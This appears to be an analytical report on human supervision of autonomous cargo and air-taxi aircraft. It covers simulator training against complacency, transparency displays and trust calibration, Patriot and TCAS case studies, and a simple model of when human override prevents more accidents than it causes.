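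Bainbridge warned against artificially raising the failure rate, because operators would stop trusting the system. If supervisors took 50 test faults a year for real ones, they would think the aircraft failed about once a week, and might start overriding software that was working well. Telling them after each test that the fault was not real prevents this mistake. Simulator drills avoid it more simply, because everyone knows that the instructor caused the failure.

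However, that knowledge may also weaken a drill. The students in the Berlin experiments had no obvious reason to think the aid's errors were staged, so they could treat them as evidence of how reliable the aid was. A supervisor who sees a failure that an instructor invented may learn how to handle it without becoming more inclined to check the real aircraft. Instructors could reduce this problem by basing drills on faults that the manufacturer has found in testing or that other operators have reported.

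In the earlier example of three aircraft and moderately reliable software, a supervisor would meet a real silent failure about once in 22 years. With 50 live tests a year, there would be 1,100 tests for every real failure, so the supervisor might well mistake the real one for another test. Supervisors would therefore have to respond to every apparent failure in the same way until the station revealed that it was a test.

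A false reading could also hide a true one, or a command given in response to a test could reach a real aircraft. The Army lost a Shadow drone when a ground station sent it an engine-stop command meant for a different aircraft. Such mistakes are harder to correct than those in airport screening, where staff can safely search a bag again, because a supervisor can't undo an unnecessary landing. Until engineers can rule out these errors, an operator should use test faults only in a simulator or on recorded flights.

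### What happened to Patriot crews

For decades, the US Army has trained people to supervise highly automated weapons. Its Patriot missile system shoots down aircraft and ballistic missiles, and in automatic mode it fires unless an operator stops it. During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, Patriot units shot down a British Tornado and a US Navy F-18. John Hawley, an Army psychologist who studied the accidents, describes them in *Patriot Wars* (2017).

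After the loss of the Tornado, commanders left Patriot in automatic mode but put the launchers on standby, so that the system could not fire before someone checked again. Radar interference then produced a false missile track. An officer at battalion headquarters ordered crews to bring their launchers to ready, intending only to prepare. Because the system was still in automatic mode, the first available launcher fired, and its missile hit the F-18. The officer either did not know which mode the crews' systems were in or forgot what that mode implied.

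*The Human Side of Automation* (Hawley, Mares and Giammanco, 2005) reports that boards of inquiry criticised training that emphasised "rote drills rather than high-level judgment". In the classroom, crews learned facts about air defence, and in the simulator they learned which buttons to press, but they got little practice using the facts to decide what to do. The paper recommends realistic scenarios, a detailed review after each one and enough time to develop expertise. It also acknowledges that instructors cannot simulate faults nobody has thought of.

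The Army had shortened training after the 1991 Gulf War, when Patriot's apparent success left it very confident in the system. Hawley says it also assigned less experienced crews. Bainbridge expected this to happen when a system has a good record. In Hawley's view, an automated system with a poorly trained crew is "a de facto fully automated system", because nobody present can tell when to stop it.

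The Army later added incidents like those of 2003 to its courses and taught trainees to question how the system had identified a target. But in 2017 Hawley wrote that the courses had not become much longer. Patriot's later record does not show whether the new training worked, because the Air Force also took over authority to approve its shots. The Army Research Laboratory had recommended changes to the automation as well as greater expertise, according to Armed Forces Journal's *Not by widgets alone*.

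Later Army research relied more on experienced people's opinions than on trials. Drzymala, Graves and colleagues (2019), in *Enhancing Training of Supervisory Control Skills for Automated Systems*, interviewed 29 Patriot soldiers and had them rank eight problems by how much harm they could do. An incomplete understanding of the system came first, with an average score of 6.9 out of 8. Automation bias came second to last, with 3.0. The soldiers may easily have underestimated automation bias, because people who follow a system's wrong advice often don't notice. The warrant officers, who are technical specialists on the system, worried about automation bias more than the others did.

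Patriot crews decide within seconds or minutes whether to fire, while a cargo aircraft's supervisor mostly decides where to land. The F-18 accident is the closest parallel between the two jobs. A person gave a simple command without understanding what the automation would do in response, so more practice at giving the command would not have helped.

### A year's training for one supervisor

Suppose a supervisor oversees three cargo aircraft and works 1,600 hours a year. The programme below would take 24 of those hours (1.5 per cent) away from normal duty, plus ten minutes of each shift.

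| When | What the supervisor does | Main target | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every three months, half a day | Handles five unannounced emergencies in a simulator, some of them combined | Practice | Evidence for unpredictable scenarios; judgement for the interval |
| In each simulator session | Meets one fault that the software misses and one wrong recommendation | Trust and attention | Evidence, but only from tests within hours |
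| In each simulator session | Watches the software deal correctly with an alarming situation | Trust | Judgement |
| After each emergency | Explains what the readings showed and why they acted or waited | Practice | Judgement, supported by the Army's experience |
| Once a month, 20 minutes | Resolves conflicting readings on a desktop computer | Practice | Judgement |
| Once a shift, 10 minutes | Chooses a landing site for one aircraft before seeing the software's choice | Attention | Evidence for returning a task; judgement for this version |
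| Once a year, half a day | Takes a test with all three aircraft and a storm | Check on readiness | Judgement |

If twenty simulated emergencies a year were divided evenly among ten kinds, each supervisor would meet each kind only twice. It would be better for every session to include the three kinds that leave the least time to think, and for the other seven to rotate through the year's remaining eight places. The supervisor would then practise the urgent ones every three months and most of the others once a year. The monthly desktop exercises could provide some of the missing practice, since diagnosing a fault from readings doesn't require a full simulator. The Army has also tried this format. *Enhancing Fire Control Decision-Making with the Patriot Cognitive Skills Trainer* describes a desktop course in decisions and problem-solving for less experienced crew members.

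None of the experiments behind this programme used supervisors of uncrewed aircraft. NASA Langley's course for remote pilots was more like the job, but it had only five trainees and no comparison group. The 2026 simulation by Wisk and NASA did not compare training methods either.

An operator could start to fill this gap with its own staff. It could give a randomly chosen half of its supervisors software failures in their next simulator session, give the others the same number of ordinary emergencies, and test everyone three months later with a silent fault and a wrong recommendation. If the two groups did equally well, either the benefit had faded or ordinary emergencies work just as well. Also testing everyone on the day of training would show which.

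## Do displays that explain the autonomy help supervisors trust it correctly?

Training can teach supervisors that the software is sometimes wrong, but during a flight they have to judge whether it is wrong at that moment. Transparency displays are meant to help them do this by showing what the software is doing, why, and how certain the predicted outcome is. In experiments with simulated military vehicles, people who could see the reasons for the software's recommendations followed bad ones less often. But extra detail sometimes cancelled the benefit, and the experiments lasted only hours, so they did not test whether it persists over months of use.

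### How much trust is the right amount?

Trust calibration is how closely a person's trust in a system matches its reliability in the current situation. The same aircraft may deserve high trust in cruise and low trust in icing, because ice adds weight and drag and makes the software's range estimates less dependable. A supervisor who trusts it equally in both conditions has miscalibrated trust in at least one of them.

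Suppose the software recommends a plan and a sound alternative exists. Let p be the chance that the plan is wrong, H the harm of following a wrong plan, and C the cost of rejecting a right one. Rejecting the plan is the better choice when pH is greater than (1 − p)C, which means when

p > C/(C + H).

If following a wrong plan does 50 times as much harm as rejecting a right one, a supervisor should accept a plan only when its chance of being wrong is below 1/51, or about 2 per cent. Suppose the software's plans are wrong once in 10,000 times in cruise and once in 20 times in icing. The supervisor should then accept them in cruise and look for an alternative in icing. But if only 1 per cent of the plans come up in icing, the overall error rate is about one in 1,700, so a supervisor who judges the software by its overall record will accept every plan, including the ones in icing. The numbers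 are invented, but any system that works well in common conditions and badly in rare ones presents the same problem.

A good display should sometimes lower trust. In *Situation Awareness–Based Agent Transparency*, a US Army report, Chen, Procci and colleagues (2014) stress that they do not expect trust to rise whenever a display shows more information. They count both accepting right advice and rejecting wrong advice as calibrated trust. A display that only made people more trusting would lead them to accept more wrong advice as well as more right advice.

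### What a display could show during a diversion

Chen and colleagues proposed a model with three levels of information, based on Endsley's division of situation awareness into noticing things, understanding them and predicting what comes next. The table applies the model to an invented case in which an air taxi has a battery fault and its software diverts it to pad B.

| Level | What it covers | What the supervisor would see | A mistake it could reveal |
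|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Current state, goal and proposed action | Diverting to pad B, landing in 6 minutes | Pad B has just closed |
| 2 | Reasons and constraints | Battery fault; energy for 9 minutes; destination 12 minutes away; pad C nearer but occupied | Pad C is now free |
| 3 | Expected outcome and its uncertainty | Should land with 3 minutes of energy left, possibly only 1; wind at pad B last measured 40 minutes ago | The wind has strengthened since |

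Chen and colleagues suggest that when time is short, a display may need to show only the proposed action and the expected outcome. Some ground stations lack even the first level. Operators of NASA Langley's drones, for example, found it hard to see which emergency landing site the software had chosen.

Displaying the reasons partly answers Bainbridge's objection that a person cannot check a computer's decisions. The supervisor in this example can't redo the calculation, but can notice that a listed fact is out of date or that an important one is missing.

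### Accepting good advice and rejecting bad

Mercado, Rupp and colleagues tested this in *Intelligent Agent Transparency in Human–Agent Teaming for Multi-UxV Management* (2016) with people who directed several kinds of uncrewed vehicle. For each mission, software recommended a plan and offered a second choice. Participants did eight missions with each of three displays. One showed only the plans, another added reasons such as the vehicles' speed and sensor coverage, and the fullest also showed what was uncertain, such as how fog would affect speed. The recommended plan was wrong in three of every eight missions because of outside information such as the commander's intentions.

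*Agent Reasoning Transparency* (Wright, Chen and colleagues, 2017) tested whether people become less complacent when software gives reasons for its advice. Complacency was measured as the number of times people accepted wrong advice. Sixty people guided a convoy of three vehicles through a simulated city while watching for threats and answering messages. Over three half-hour missions, the software suggested 18 changes of route, six of them wrong. One group saw only the suggestions. Another also saw a reason for each, such as dense fog on the current route. A third saw the reason and how many hours old the report behind it was.

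The table gives the results. Mercado and colleagues' figures come from *The Operationalisation of Agent Transparency and Evidence for Its Impact* (Bhaskara, 2017), a review for Australia's defence department.

| Experiment | Display | Right advice accepted | Wrong advice rejected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mercado and colleagues | Plans only | About 76 per cent | About 55 per cent |
| | Plans and reasons | 87 per cent | 67 per cent |
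| | Plans, reasons and uncertainty | 89 per cent | 81 per cent |
| Wright and colleagues, first experiment | Suggestion only | 93 per cent | 46 per cent |
| | Suggestion and reason | 91 per cent | 81 per cent |
| | Suggestion, reason and age of report | 94 per cent | 56 per cent |

Seeing the reasons for advice helped people tell good advice from bad in both experiments. They did not reject much more of the right advice, as they would have if the reasons had only made them more suspicious. In Mercado and colleagues' experiment, participants made the right choice in about 86 per cent of missions with the fullest display, compared with 68 per cent when they saw only the plans.

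These rates can't carry over to a highly reliable aircraft. Suppose a supervisor received 10,000 recommendations, ten of them wrong, and behaved like participants with Mercado and colleagues' fullest display. The supervisor would reject eight of the ten wrong ones but also about 1,100 right ones. Real supervisors would soon learn to accept recommendations more readily, and would then probably miss more of the wrong ones. The experiments show that showing reasons can improve judgement when a third of the advice is wrong, but not how much of the improvement remains when almost all of it is right.

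Both experiments also tested mistakes in which the participant had information that the software had not taken into account. An air taxi supervisor who hears that a fire has closed a landing site is in the same position. Bhaskara points out that in Mercado and colleagues' experiment the supporting information was always accurate, even when the recommendation was wrong. A faulty sensor is a harder case. If an aircraft's battery sensor reads too high, the software may choose a site that is too far away, and the display will show a clear but false reason for the choice. To reveal that mistake, the display would have to show a second, independent estimate of the energy left.

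### When more detail did not help

Wright and colleagues' third group received the same information as the second group plus one more fact, yet accepted wrong advice more than twice as often. The extra fact was ambiguous, since a six-hour-old report of fog might or might not still matter. Mercado and colleagues' display showed explicitly which part of the plan was uncertain, which may be why it helped. A supervisor who reads "may land with only one minute of energy left" doesn't have to work out what "wind last measured 40 minutes ago" implies.

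The same group trusted the software most, with an average trust rating of 61.6 on a scale from 12 to 84. The group that saw only the suggestion and the reason showed better judgement, but its average rating was 54.4. A company that tested its display only by asking supervisors how much they trusted the aircraft could therefore easily choose the worse design.

In a second experiment, the map also showed hazards on the alternative route, which participants in the first experiment could not see. Giving reasons for the advice then made little difference to how much wrong advice people accepted. An explanation may add less when people can already see most of what they need, so a good map of weather and closed pads might provide some of the same benefit as an explanation.

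Bhaskara's review covers five studies, including earlier reports of these two. Showing reasons generally improved decisions, but adding predictions or uncertainty did so less reliably. In one route-planning experiment, people who also saw predictions of how much fuel and battery power each route would use burned more fuel than people who saw only the reasons. In another study, people monitored a robot travelling with a squad of soldiers. Predictions helped them understand the robot's reasoning and foresee what would happen next, but this improvement was not evident when the display also included uncertainty.

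Stowers, Kasdaglis and colleagues (2020), in *The IMPACT of Agent Transparency on Human Performance*, studied people defending a base with a team of vehicles. In a 2016 report by Stowers's group, participants accepted correct advice most often when they saw reasons, predictions and uncertainty together, but found this display the least usable. According to Bhaskara, the 2016 report did not give the statistics needed to tell whether these differences were due to chance.

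Chen was an author of at least four of the five studies in Bhaskara's review, so independent tests are especially valuable. *Agent Transparency, Situation Awareness, Mental Workload, and Operator Performance*, a later systematic review by van de Merwe, Mallam and Nazir (2024), also found inconsistent results. Some studies reported better situation awareness overall, while in others the results varied with the display's design and how researchers measured awareness.

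### The cost of reading

More information takes time to read, and Chen and colleagues expected it to increase workload. But workload ratings stayed about the same in all three studies in Bhaskara's review that measured them, and response times rose in only one of three.

But participants in Wright and colleagues' experiments had an easier task than real supervisors, because the simulation paused once they acknowledged a suggestion and stayed paused until they decided. A real aircraft keeps flying and using energy while its supervisor reads. A supervisor of three aircraft who spends 30 seconds reading the reasons for one diversion is not watching the other two during that time. Bhaskara noted that researchers had yet to test whether time pressure or extra work would remove the benefit.

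Leaving out the explanation can also slow supervisors down. *Human Supervision of Multiple Autonomous Vehicles* (Ruff and Calhoun, 2013) summarises a US Air Force experiment in which people planned routes for one or three simulated drones. They took longer when the automation did more of the work, because they were checking its imperfect plans. Ruff and Calhoun concluded that highly automated systems especially need an efficient way to communicate their reasons. A short explanation could therefore save a supervisor time if it replaced a longer search through other screens.

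### Ships and control rooms

Some of the better evidence comes from people who supervise machines professionally. In *The Influence of Agent Transparency and Complexity*, Van de Merwe, Mallam and colleagues had 34 ship navigators interpret information from a system that autonomously steers a vessel to avoid collisions and groundings. Van de Merwe's dissertation, *Agent Transparency and Human Performance in Supervisory Control*, reports that the amount of explanation affected navigators' awareness and performance but not their mental workload. Navigators and air taxi supervisors have similar tasks because both must judge a manoeuvre that the software has already worked out.

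Skraaning and Jamieson (2019) draw a more cautious conclusion from research on control rooms. In *Human Performance Benefits of The Automation Transparency Design Principle*, they conclude that transparency may be a powerful remedy when the hidden automation controls individual components of a complex system, but warn designers against assuming the same for automation that behaves more like an independent agent. An airliner's autothrottle is component-level automation, and a plain indication that it was no longer controlling speed might have helped the Asiana crew at San Francisco. Software that assesses a fault, compares landing sites and diverts the aircraft is more like an independent agent, and the evidence that transparency helps with this kind of automation is weaker.

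A record of the software's reasons is also useful after a flight. In *Towards a Deeper Understanding of Automation Transparency*, a report on nuclear plants, Skraaning, Jamieson and Joe (2020) argue that when automation fails, regulators and plant owners must be able to trace what it did. Investigators of a bad diversion would need a similar record, even if the supervisor had no time to read it.

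### Getting back a current picture

Displays can also help someone who is out of the loop, such as a supervisor who has just taken over two aircraft from a colleague. Ruff and Calhoun describe an aid for switching between the cameras of two drones. It pulled back to a high, computer-generated view of the surroundings and then moved in on the second drone, instead of cutting straight to the new view. This delayed the new picture by several seconds, but people then made better decisions about where to point the camera. A handover screen could show where an aircraft is, where it is going and what has changed in the past ten minutes before it offers any commands.

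Vibration might draw attention to a hazard without adding to a crowded screen. In *Human Situational Awareness and Workload during Heterogeneous Autonomous Vehicle Hazard Monitoring* (2026), Wang, Xing and colleagues at Cranfield University had 18 people monitor a simulated car and drone as other vehicles closed in. Participants used screens, a vest that vibrated on the side of the hazard, or both. They rated their own awareness higher with the vest than with screens alone, and their workload ratings did not change significantly. But each hazard came after about ten seconds and began with a warning sound, so participants had no chance to become complacent. The analysis also used these ratings rather than how accurately participants reported the hazards.

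The number of aircraft limits what a display can do. Xu, Garcia and colleagues (2026), in *FleetScape*, gave six experienced drone pilots a headset that showed a building inspection as a three-dimensional miniature, including each drone and its route. The pilots kept track of five to ten drones. With more, up to 15, they switched to reacting when something went wrong. A supervisor who works that way will read an explanation only after an alert.

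### What the supervisor still has to do

An explanation helps only supervisors who read it. Three participants in a study by Wright and colleagues fell asleep during their sessions and had to leave the study. Supervisors who stay awake may still stop reading, because explanations of normal landings will look much alike and Wickens's model of attention predicts that people rarely look at a display where little happens.

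Designers could have the station raise an alert when the software's uncertainty passes a limit, for example when an aircraft might land with less than two minutes of energy left. In icing, such an alert could show supervisors that they should trust the software less than usual. It would not help with the faulty battery sensor, because the software would calculate a comfortable margin from the false reading. Supervisors would still have to check some readings unprompted, a habit that complacency erodes.

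Reading explanations also gives supervisors little practice at making decisions. In Mercado and colleagues' experiment, participants who rejected the first plan took the second, and in Wright and colleagues' experiment, a rejection left the convoy on its original route. Chen and colleagues allow that a person may rightly reject the software's plan but replace it with another bad one. A supervisor who rejects pad B still has to find somewhere else to land, and may have spent years approving sites that the software chose.

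## Does human intervention still add safety once the aircraft is more reliable than a person?

A supervisor who overrules the software may prevent a crash or cause one. Supervisors add safety if they prevent more crashes than they cause, which depends on more than the software's average reliability. Someone who would crash far more often than the software if they flew alone can still prevent accidents, provided they step in mostly when the software is failing. But as failures become rarer, supervisors have fewer accidents to prevent and just as many opportunities to interfere with a flight that is going well.

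### Rescues and mistakes

Let a be the number of software failures per flight hour that would cause an accident if nobody intervened, and r the chance that the supervisor rescues the aircraft from one. Let u be the number of mistaken interventions per flight hour, and h the chance that one of them causes an accident. Without a supervisor there are a accidents per hour. With one there are

a(1 − r) + uh,

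so the supervisor reduces accidents when

a × r > u × h.

Suppose the supervisor rescues half of the failing aircraft (r = 0.5) and intervenes by mistake once in 10,000 hours (u = 0.0001), and one in 100 of those mistakes causes an accident (h = 0.01). All figures in this calculation are illustrations, not measurements. The table shows the expected accidents in 10 million flight hours for two aircraft, one ten times as reliable as the other.

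| | a = 0.00001 | a = 0.000001 |
|---|---|---|
| Accidents without a supervisor | 100 | 10 |
| Accidents the supervisor prevents | 50 | 5 |
| Accidents the supervisor causes | 10 | 10 |
| Accidents with a supervisor | 60 | 15 |

The same supervisor makes the first aircraft safer and the second less safe, and the break-even point is one failure in 500,000 hours. *Human versus automation in responding to failures* uses similar reasoning to decide whether a person or a machine should detect a failure. It also accounts for how bad each kind of error is, which matters here because most needless diversions waste time and money but kill no one.

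Complacency lowers r. With the less reliable aircraft, the supervisor has to rescue more than one failing aircraft in ten to prevent more accidents than they cause. If complacency cuts r to 0.05, the supervisor prevents five accidents and still causes ten. However, an inattentive supervisor may also interfere less. If r and u fall in the same proportion, the benefit shrinks towards zero but never turns into harm. The worst case is a supervisor who misses real failures and still gives needless commands, as some of the bored participants in the four-hour drone missions might have done.

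Limiting the available commands lowers h. If the supervisor can only choose among approved landing sites, perhaps one mistake in 10,000 causes an accident instead of one in 100. Mistakes would then cause 0.1 accidents in 10 million hours instead of ten. A supervisor of the more reliable aircraft would prevent more accidents than they caused by rescuing just over 1 per cent of failing flights.

### Familiar and unfamiliar conditions

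An average failure rate also hides differences between flights. Suppose an aircraft spends one hour in 1,000 in conditions its developers never tested, and fails once every 1,000 hours there. In tested conditions, it fails once every 10 million hours. Over 10 million hours of flight, it would fail about 11 times, with ten of those failures in the 10,000 hours spent in untested conditions.

With the r, u and h in the table, a supervisor who might intervene at any time prevents about five or six accidents and causes ten. A supervisor who leaves the software alone in familiar conditions prevents five and causes about 0.01. Only the second supervisor makes flying safer, although the two are equally skilled and the aircraft's average reliability is the same.

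Unfamiliar conditions can be hard to recognise. Some are obvious, such as a volcanic ash cloud, but others come from how people use the airspace in practice. The NASA report *Human Performance Contributions to Safety in Commercial Aviation* (Holbrook, Stewart and colleagues, 2019) describes an analysis of more than 10 million arrivals at 32 US airports. Only 12.4 per cent of the arrivals fully kept to the heights and path of the published route. The analysis didn't establish why, and many of the deviations may have been sensible ways around storms or other traffic. Developers who tested their software only on the published routes would have missed much of ordinary flying.

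### The accidents that pilots prevent

Holbrook and colleagues object that the usual safety argument for removing pilots counts only the pilots' failures. People who make this argument often point out that human error plays a part in up to 80 per cent of aviation accidents. Uber, which once planned an air taxi service, argued from accident causes that the safest course was to reach full autonomy as quickly as possible. But if 80 of 100 accidents involve human error, removing the pilots can prevent at most those 80, and it adds every accident that the pilots had been preventing. Hardly anyone collects data on the accidents pilots prevent, so Holbrook and colleagues call safety forecasts for autonomous aircraft that ignore them "inherently suspect".

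One estimate is that 20 per cent of flights have a malfunction that requires the crew to intervene. The chance of a fatal accident on a commercial jet flight is about one in five million, so about a million flights have such a malfunction for every fatal accident. Pilots don't necessarily prevent a million crashes for each one that happens, because many of these malfunctions are minor. The crew also handles them partly because designers left them the job, and software could switch to a backup pump just as well. The 20 per cent figure is a guide to how much work software would have to take over, but not much of a guide to risk.

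Pilots also act before anything has gone wrong, which a count of rescues would miss. In recorded flight data, Holbrook and colleagues found a crew that reset its speed early and so avoided descending through 1,000 feet too fast. NASA researchers repeated the argument in *The Important Data You Don't See* (2024), published by ALPA, the US airline pilots' union, which has an obvious interest in it. An air taxi supervisor could do some of this preventive work, for example by holding a flight on the ground when a storm is building near its destination.

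Sarter, Panesar and Bhardwaj (2023) provide the best collection of crew rescues in *The Contributions of Human Operators to Safety and Risk Mitigation*, a study for the FAA. They analysed 14 airline accidents in which the crew prevented the worst outcome. They expect airliners to keep needing pilots for hidden hardware or software faults, failures that designers did not anticipate, and faults that set off too many alarms at once.

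One of the 14 is Qantas Flight 72, in 2008. False sensor data led the flight computers of an Airbus A330 to push its nose down twice during the cruise, injuring many people on board. The crew regained control and landed at a remote Australian airfield. Software that acts on false data may not detect the error, which is the strongest reason to have someone outside the software who can question its actions. A ground supervisor without flight controls could not have pulled the nose up, and the dives were over in seconds. But the supervisor could still have decided to land early instead of continuing for hours with a faulty computer.

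People on the ground had even less time to intervene in April 2026, when General Atomics' YFQ-42A, a prototype uncrewed fighter, crashed shortly after take-off in California. A joint review by the company and the Air Force attributed the crash to an autopilot miscalculation involving the aircraft's weight and centre of gravity. A person who checked those figures before take-off might have caught the error, but probably no one on the ground could have done much once the aircraft was in the air.

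Sarter and colleagues chose their 14 accidents because the crews did well, so the collection is biased in the opposite direction from ordinary accident records. They also compare similar emergencies that ended differently, including TransAsia Airways Flight 235, which crashed in Taipei in 2015 after one engine lost power and the crew shut down the working one. Nobody can estimate the ratio of rescues to mistakes from cases picked for their outcomes.

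### Fighters that pull up by themselves

The best record of automation rescuing people comes from the F-16. According to Lockheed Martin's *Auto GCAS*, 75 per cent of F-16 pilot deaths happened when the pilot flew an undamaged aircraft into the ground, sometimes after blacking out in a hard turn. The automatic ground collision avoidance system (Auto GCAS) compares the aircraft's predicted path with a digital map of the terrain. If a collision is imminent, it rolls the wings level and pulls up hard.

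Lockheed Martin credits Auto GCAS with saving 13 pilots and 12 aircraft since late 2014. The head of the company's Israeli branch gave the same totals in December 2026 when she announced that Israel would install the system on its F-16s, according to NEWSru.co.il's *Израильские F-16 оснастят американской системой предотвращения столкновения с землей* (2026). The US Navy also plans to install it, as Aviation Week's *U.S. Navy Set To Install Auto GCAS* reports.

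The same calculation applies when the roles are reversed and the software rescues a pilot who has failed to act. The mistaken intervention is then a needless pull-up. The designers kept such mistakes rare by making the system wait until the last instant, by which time any pilot who was going to act would have done so. They also gave it a single manoeuvre. According to Air Combat Command, the system pulled up 1,670 times in tests without a failure, which is still compatible with a failure rate of about one in 560. Even so, pilots resisted it fiercely at first, according to ASASI's *Distrust of Automation* (2021), a set of slides from an Australian air safety society. Work by Lyons, Ho and colleagues indicates that test pilots' trust in the system depended heavily on its avoiding needless activations.

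Auto GCAS is good evidence that software should have final authority when only a second or two remains, but weaker evidence against keeping a supervisor who has several minutes to choose a landing site. The totals also leave out needless pull-ups. Engineers can identify an automatic system's activations from its data, while most rescues by pilots go unrecorded, so published counts will tend to make automation look better than people.

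### When pilots ignore a collision warning

Airliners carry TCAS, a system that instructs pilots to climb or descend when another aircraft comes dangerously close. Eurocontrol, the European air traffic organisation, used radar data to check how well pilots obeyed these instructions. FlightGlobal reports that eight seconds after the first instruction, pilots had followed it correctly in only 38 per cent of cases. In nearly 24 per cent they had not followed it, and in 33 per cent they were going the opposite way. IFATCA's *TCAS Needs Your Help!*, a reminder from the controllers' and pilots' federations, says the results agree with earlier studies.

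Pilots report complying more often. *TCAS RA NOT FOLLOWED* summarises a survey of 3,800 pilots by Eurocontrol and the airline association IATA, in which pilots said they had not followed 15 per cent of instructions and had gone the opposite way in 6 per cent of cases. Some of the gap may come from slow reactions, since an aircraft that was climbing when its pilot got an instruction to descend may still be climbing eight seconds later. Pilots may also not realise, or not admit, that they responded wrongly.

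Disobeying an instruction is not always a mistake. In the survey, pilots' main reason for disobeying was that they could see the other aircraft, and US pilots are allowed to disregard TCAS if seeing it lets them keep safely clear. Eurocontrol acknowledged that it could not easily determine from its study whether disobedience made flying less safe. The data therefore suggest that u is high when people have seconds to respond, but they don't provide a value for h.

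Human intervention can cause an accident when it overrides a correct automated instruction. In July 2002, the crew of a Tupolev over southern Germany followed a controller's instruction to descend, although their collision avoidance system (TCAS) had instructed them to climb. They hit a cargo aircraft whose crew was descending in response to its own TCAS, and all 71 people on the two aircraft died. Airbus later gave the A380 and A350 an autopilot that flies the avoidance manoeuvre itself, partly because it feared that pilots would react slowly or wrongly, according to 50 Sky Shades. In Boeing's air taxi concept, the aircraft also avoids an imminent collision without waiting for its supervisor.

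### Do people and AI decide better together?

Researchers outside aviation have tested whether a person improves on an AI system's decisions. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 106 experiments that measured people alone, AI alone and the two together. On average, the two together did 0.23 standard deviations worse than the better of the two alone. According to MIT Sloan, combinations worked best on tasks where people outperformed the AI. If aircraft follow the same pattern, a supervisor is most likely to make things worse once the software flies better than a person.

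This may not apply to supervisors, because in many such experiments a person makes the final decision on every case, while a supervisor leaves nearly every decision to the software. Average performance can also hide the rare errors that cause crashes, which matter most in aviation. Suppose software chooses landing sites for 10,000 diversions and picks ten that would lead to a crash. A supervisor corrects five of the ten but also replaces 100 good sites with slightly worse ones. Five fewer aircraft crash, even though the share of best choices falls from 99.9 to about 99 per cent.

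The experiments date from 2020 to mid-2023, and AI has improved a great deal since then. It now outperforms people on more tasks, and on those tasks a person may lower the score. The experiments' age is therefore not a reason to dismiss the result.

Medical diagnosis is a more hopeful example. Max Planck Society's *Human–AI collectives make the most accurate medical diagnoses* reports that, across more than 40,000 diagnoses of about 2,100 written cases, groups combining people and AI were more accurate than either alone, because people and AI make different errors that partly cancel out. That benefit depends on the person reaching an independent judgement. A supervisor who approves a landing site the software has already proposed adds little independent information. Picking a site before seeing the software's choice adds more, but there is time for that only when the problem develops slowly.

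### Better routine work, worse failures

So far the calculation has treated r as a fixed property of the supervisor, but automation can change it. The 2014 meta-analysis by Onnasch and colleagues, which Wickens presented at NASA, measured this effect across 18 experiments using a rank correlation, where 1 means that more automation always went with better performance and −1 means that it always went with worse. The average correlation was 0.51 for routine work and −0.34 for taking over after the automation failed.

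The contrast was sharper in experiments where the automation went from analysing information to choosing the action, as an autonomous aircraft does. The averages in those experiments were 0.68 and −0.90, though the second appears to rest on only two experiments. Wickens calls this pattern the lumberjack effect, because a taller tree falls harder.

More automation can still reduce accidents overall if failures become rare enough, even if supervisors handle those failures worse. Their worse performance matters more when deciding whether to rely on them as a safeguard. A safety case that assumes r = 0.5 because pilots achieved it with less automation would be too optimistic if r has since fallen to 0.1.

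Most of the 18 experiments used students. In *The Absence of Degree of Automation Trade-Offs in Complex Work Settings*, Jamieson and Skraaning (2020) tested crews of licensed nuclear operators, who followed realistic procedures with differing amounts of automated help in a full simulator of their control room. Crews were more aware of the situation when they had more automation, and the researchers found no loss of performance when something failed. They had argued in an earlier exchange that simple and complex systems differ in kind, so results from simple laboratory tasks may not predict how people do complex work.

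Wickens, Onnasch and colleagues, in *Absence of DOA Effect But No Proper Test of the Lumberjack Effect*, objected that the automation never failed in the experiment. A valve in the plant failed, but the software that guided the crews through their procedures kept working. They also pointed out that the experiment had only eight crews in each condition, did not measure routine performance, and measured awareness by asking which readings were important rather than what the readings were. The crews' ratings suggested that they felt more out of the loop with more automation.

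The objection about the valve is the most important one for aircraft. The experiment resembles the situation of a supervisor whose software correctly handles a blocked landing pad. It gives some reassurance that more automation need not make such events harder to follow, but much less about cases where the software has misjudged the battery. Wickens and colleagues acknowledge that it is still unclear whether the trade-off holds for professionals in realistic settings.

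### How much should the supervisor be able to do?

Designers can give a supervisor full override, a short menu of safe commands, the ability to intervene only when the software requests it, or no way to intervene in flight. The table shows the number of accidents in 10 million flight hours for each option, calculated from invented values.

| Design | r | u | h | Accidents if a = 0.00001 | Accidents if a = 0.000001 |
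|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full override | 0.5 | 0.0001 | 0.01 | 60 | 15 |
| Short menu | 0.2 | 0.0001 | 0.0001 | 80.1 | 8.1 |
| Only on request | 0.1 | 0.000001 | 0.0001 | 90 | 9 |
| No intervention | 0 | 0 | – | 100 | 10 |

Full override is the best choice for the less reliable aircraft because it rescues the most flights, but it is the worst choice for the more reliable one, where a short menu is best. With these values, the menu becomes better than full override once the software fails less often than about once in 300,000 hours. A company could therefore give supervisors broad powers at first and narrow them as it gathers evidence that the software is reliable.

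A menu of commands is safe only if every command on it is safe. Suppose one mistaken command in 100 stops the engine in flight, which always causes a crash. Then h returns to about 0.01, and accidents with the more reliable aircraft rise from about eight to 18. Several drone crews have lost aircraft through fuel and engine controls, so the example is plausible. Software could reject dangerous commands, such as an order to fly to a site beyond the aircraft's range. But if the check uses the same faulty battery reading as the rest of the software, it may approve a site the aircraft can't reach or reject the only good one.

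Intervention on request prevents most unnecessary interventions, and it suits problems the software can recognise, such as two landing sites that look equally good. It does not help with faults the software cannot detect in itself, which are the best reason for having a supervisor. A separate monitor could catch some of these faults, such as a ground system that compares the aircraft's reported position with radar and alerts the supervisor when they disagree. The supervisor would still start work on the problem late and with little knowledge of the flight.

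Removing people's ability to command the aircraft in flight makes most sense where they would have only seconds to act, or where a small drone can land safely almost anywhere. People could still add safety by refusing to launch in bad weather, warning air traffic controllers about an aircraft in trouble, or grounding the fleet. If a software update contains a fault that will eventually affect every aircraft, stopping further departures after the first failure may prevent more accidents than any override. A needless grounding mostly costs money.

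To choose between these designs on evidence, an operator would need to record every intervention and replay the flight in a simulator to see what the software would have done alone. Data on supervisors' mistakes would accumulate faster than data on their rescues. If supervisors intervene wrongly once in 10,000 hours, a fleet that flies 100,000 hours a year should see about ten wrong interventions in its first year. If a supervisor has to correct the software once in a million hours, the same fleet would see one such case every ten years on average. An operator that judged its supervisors on the first few years of data might remove them before they had any chance to save an aircraft.
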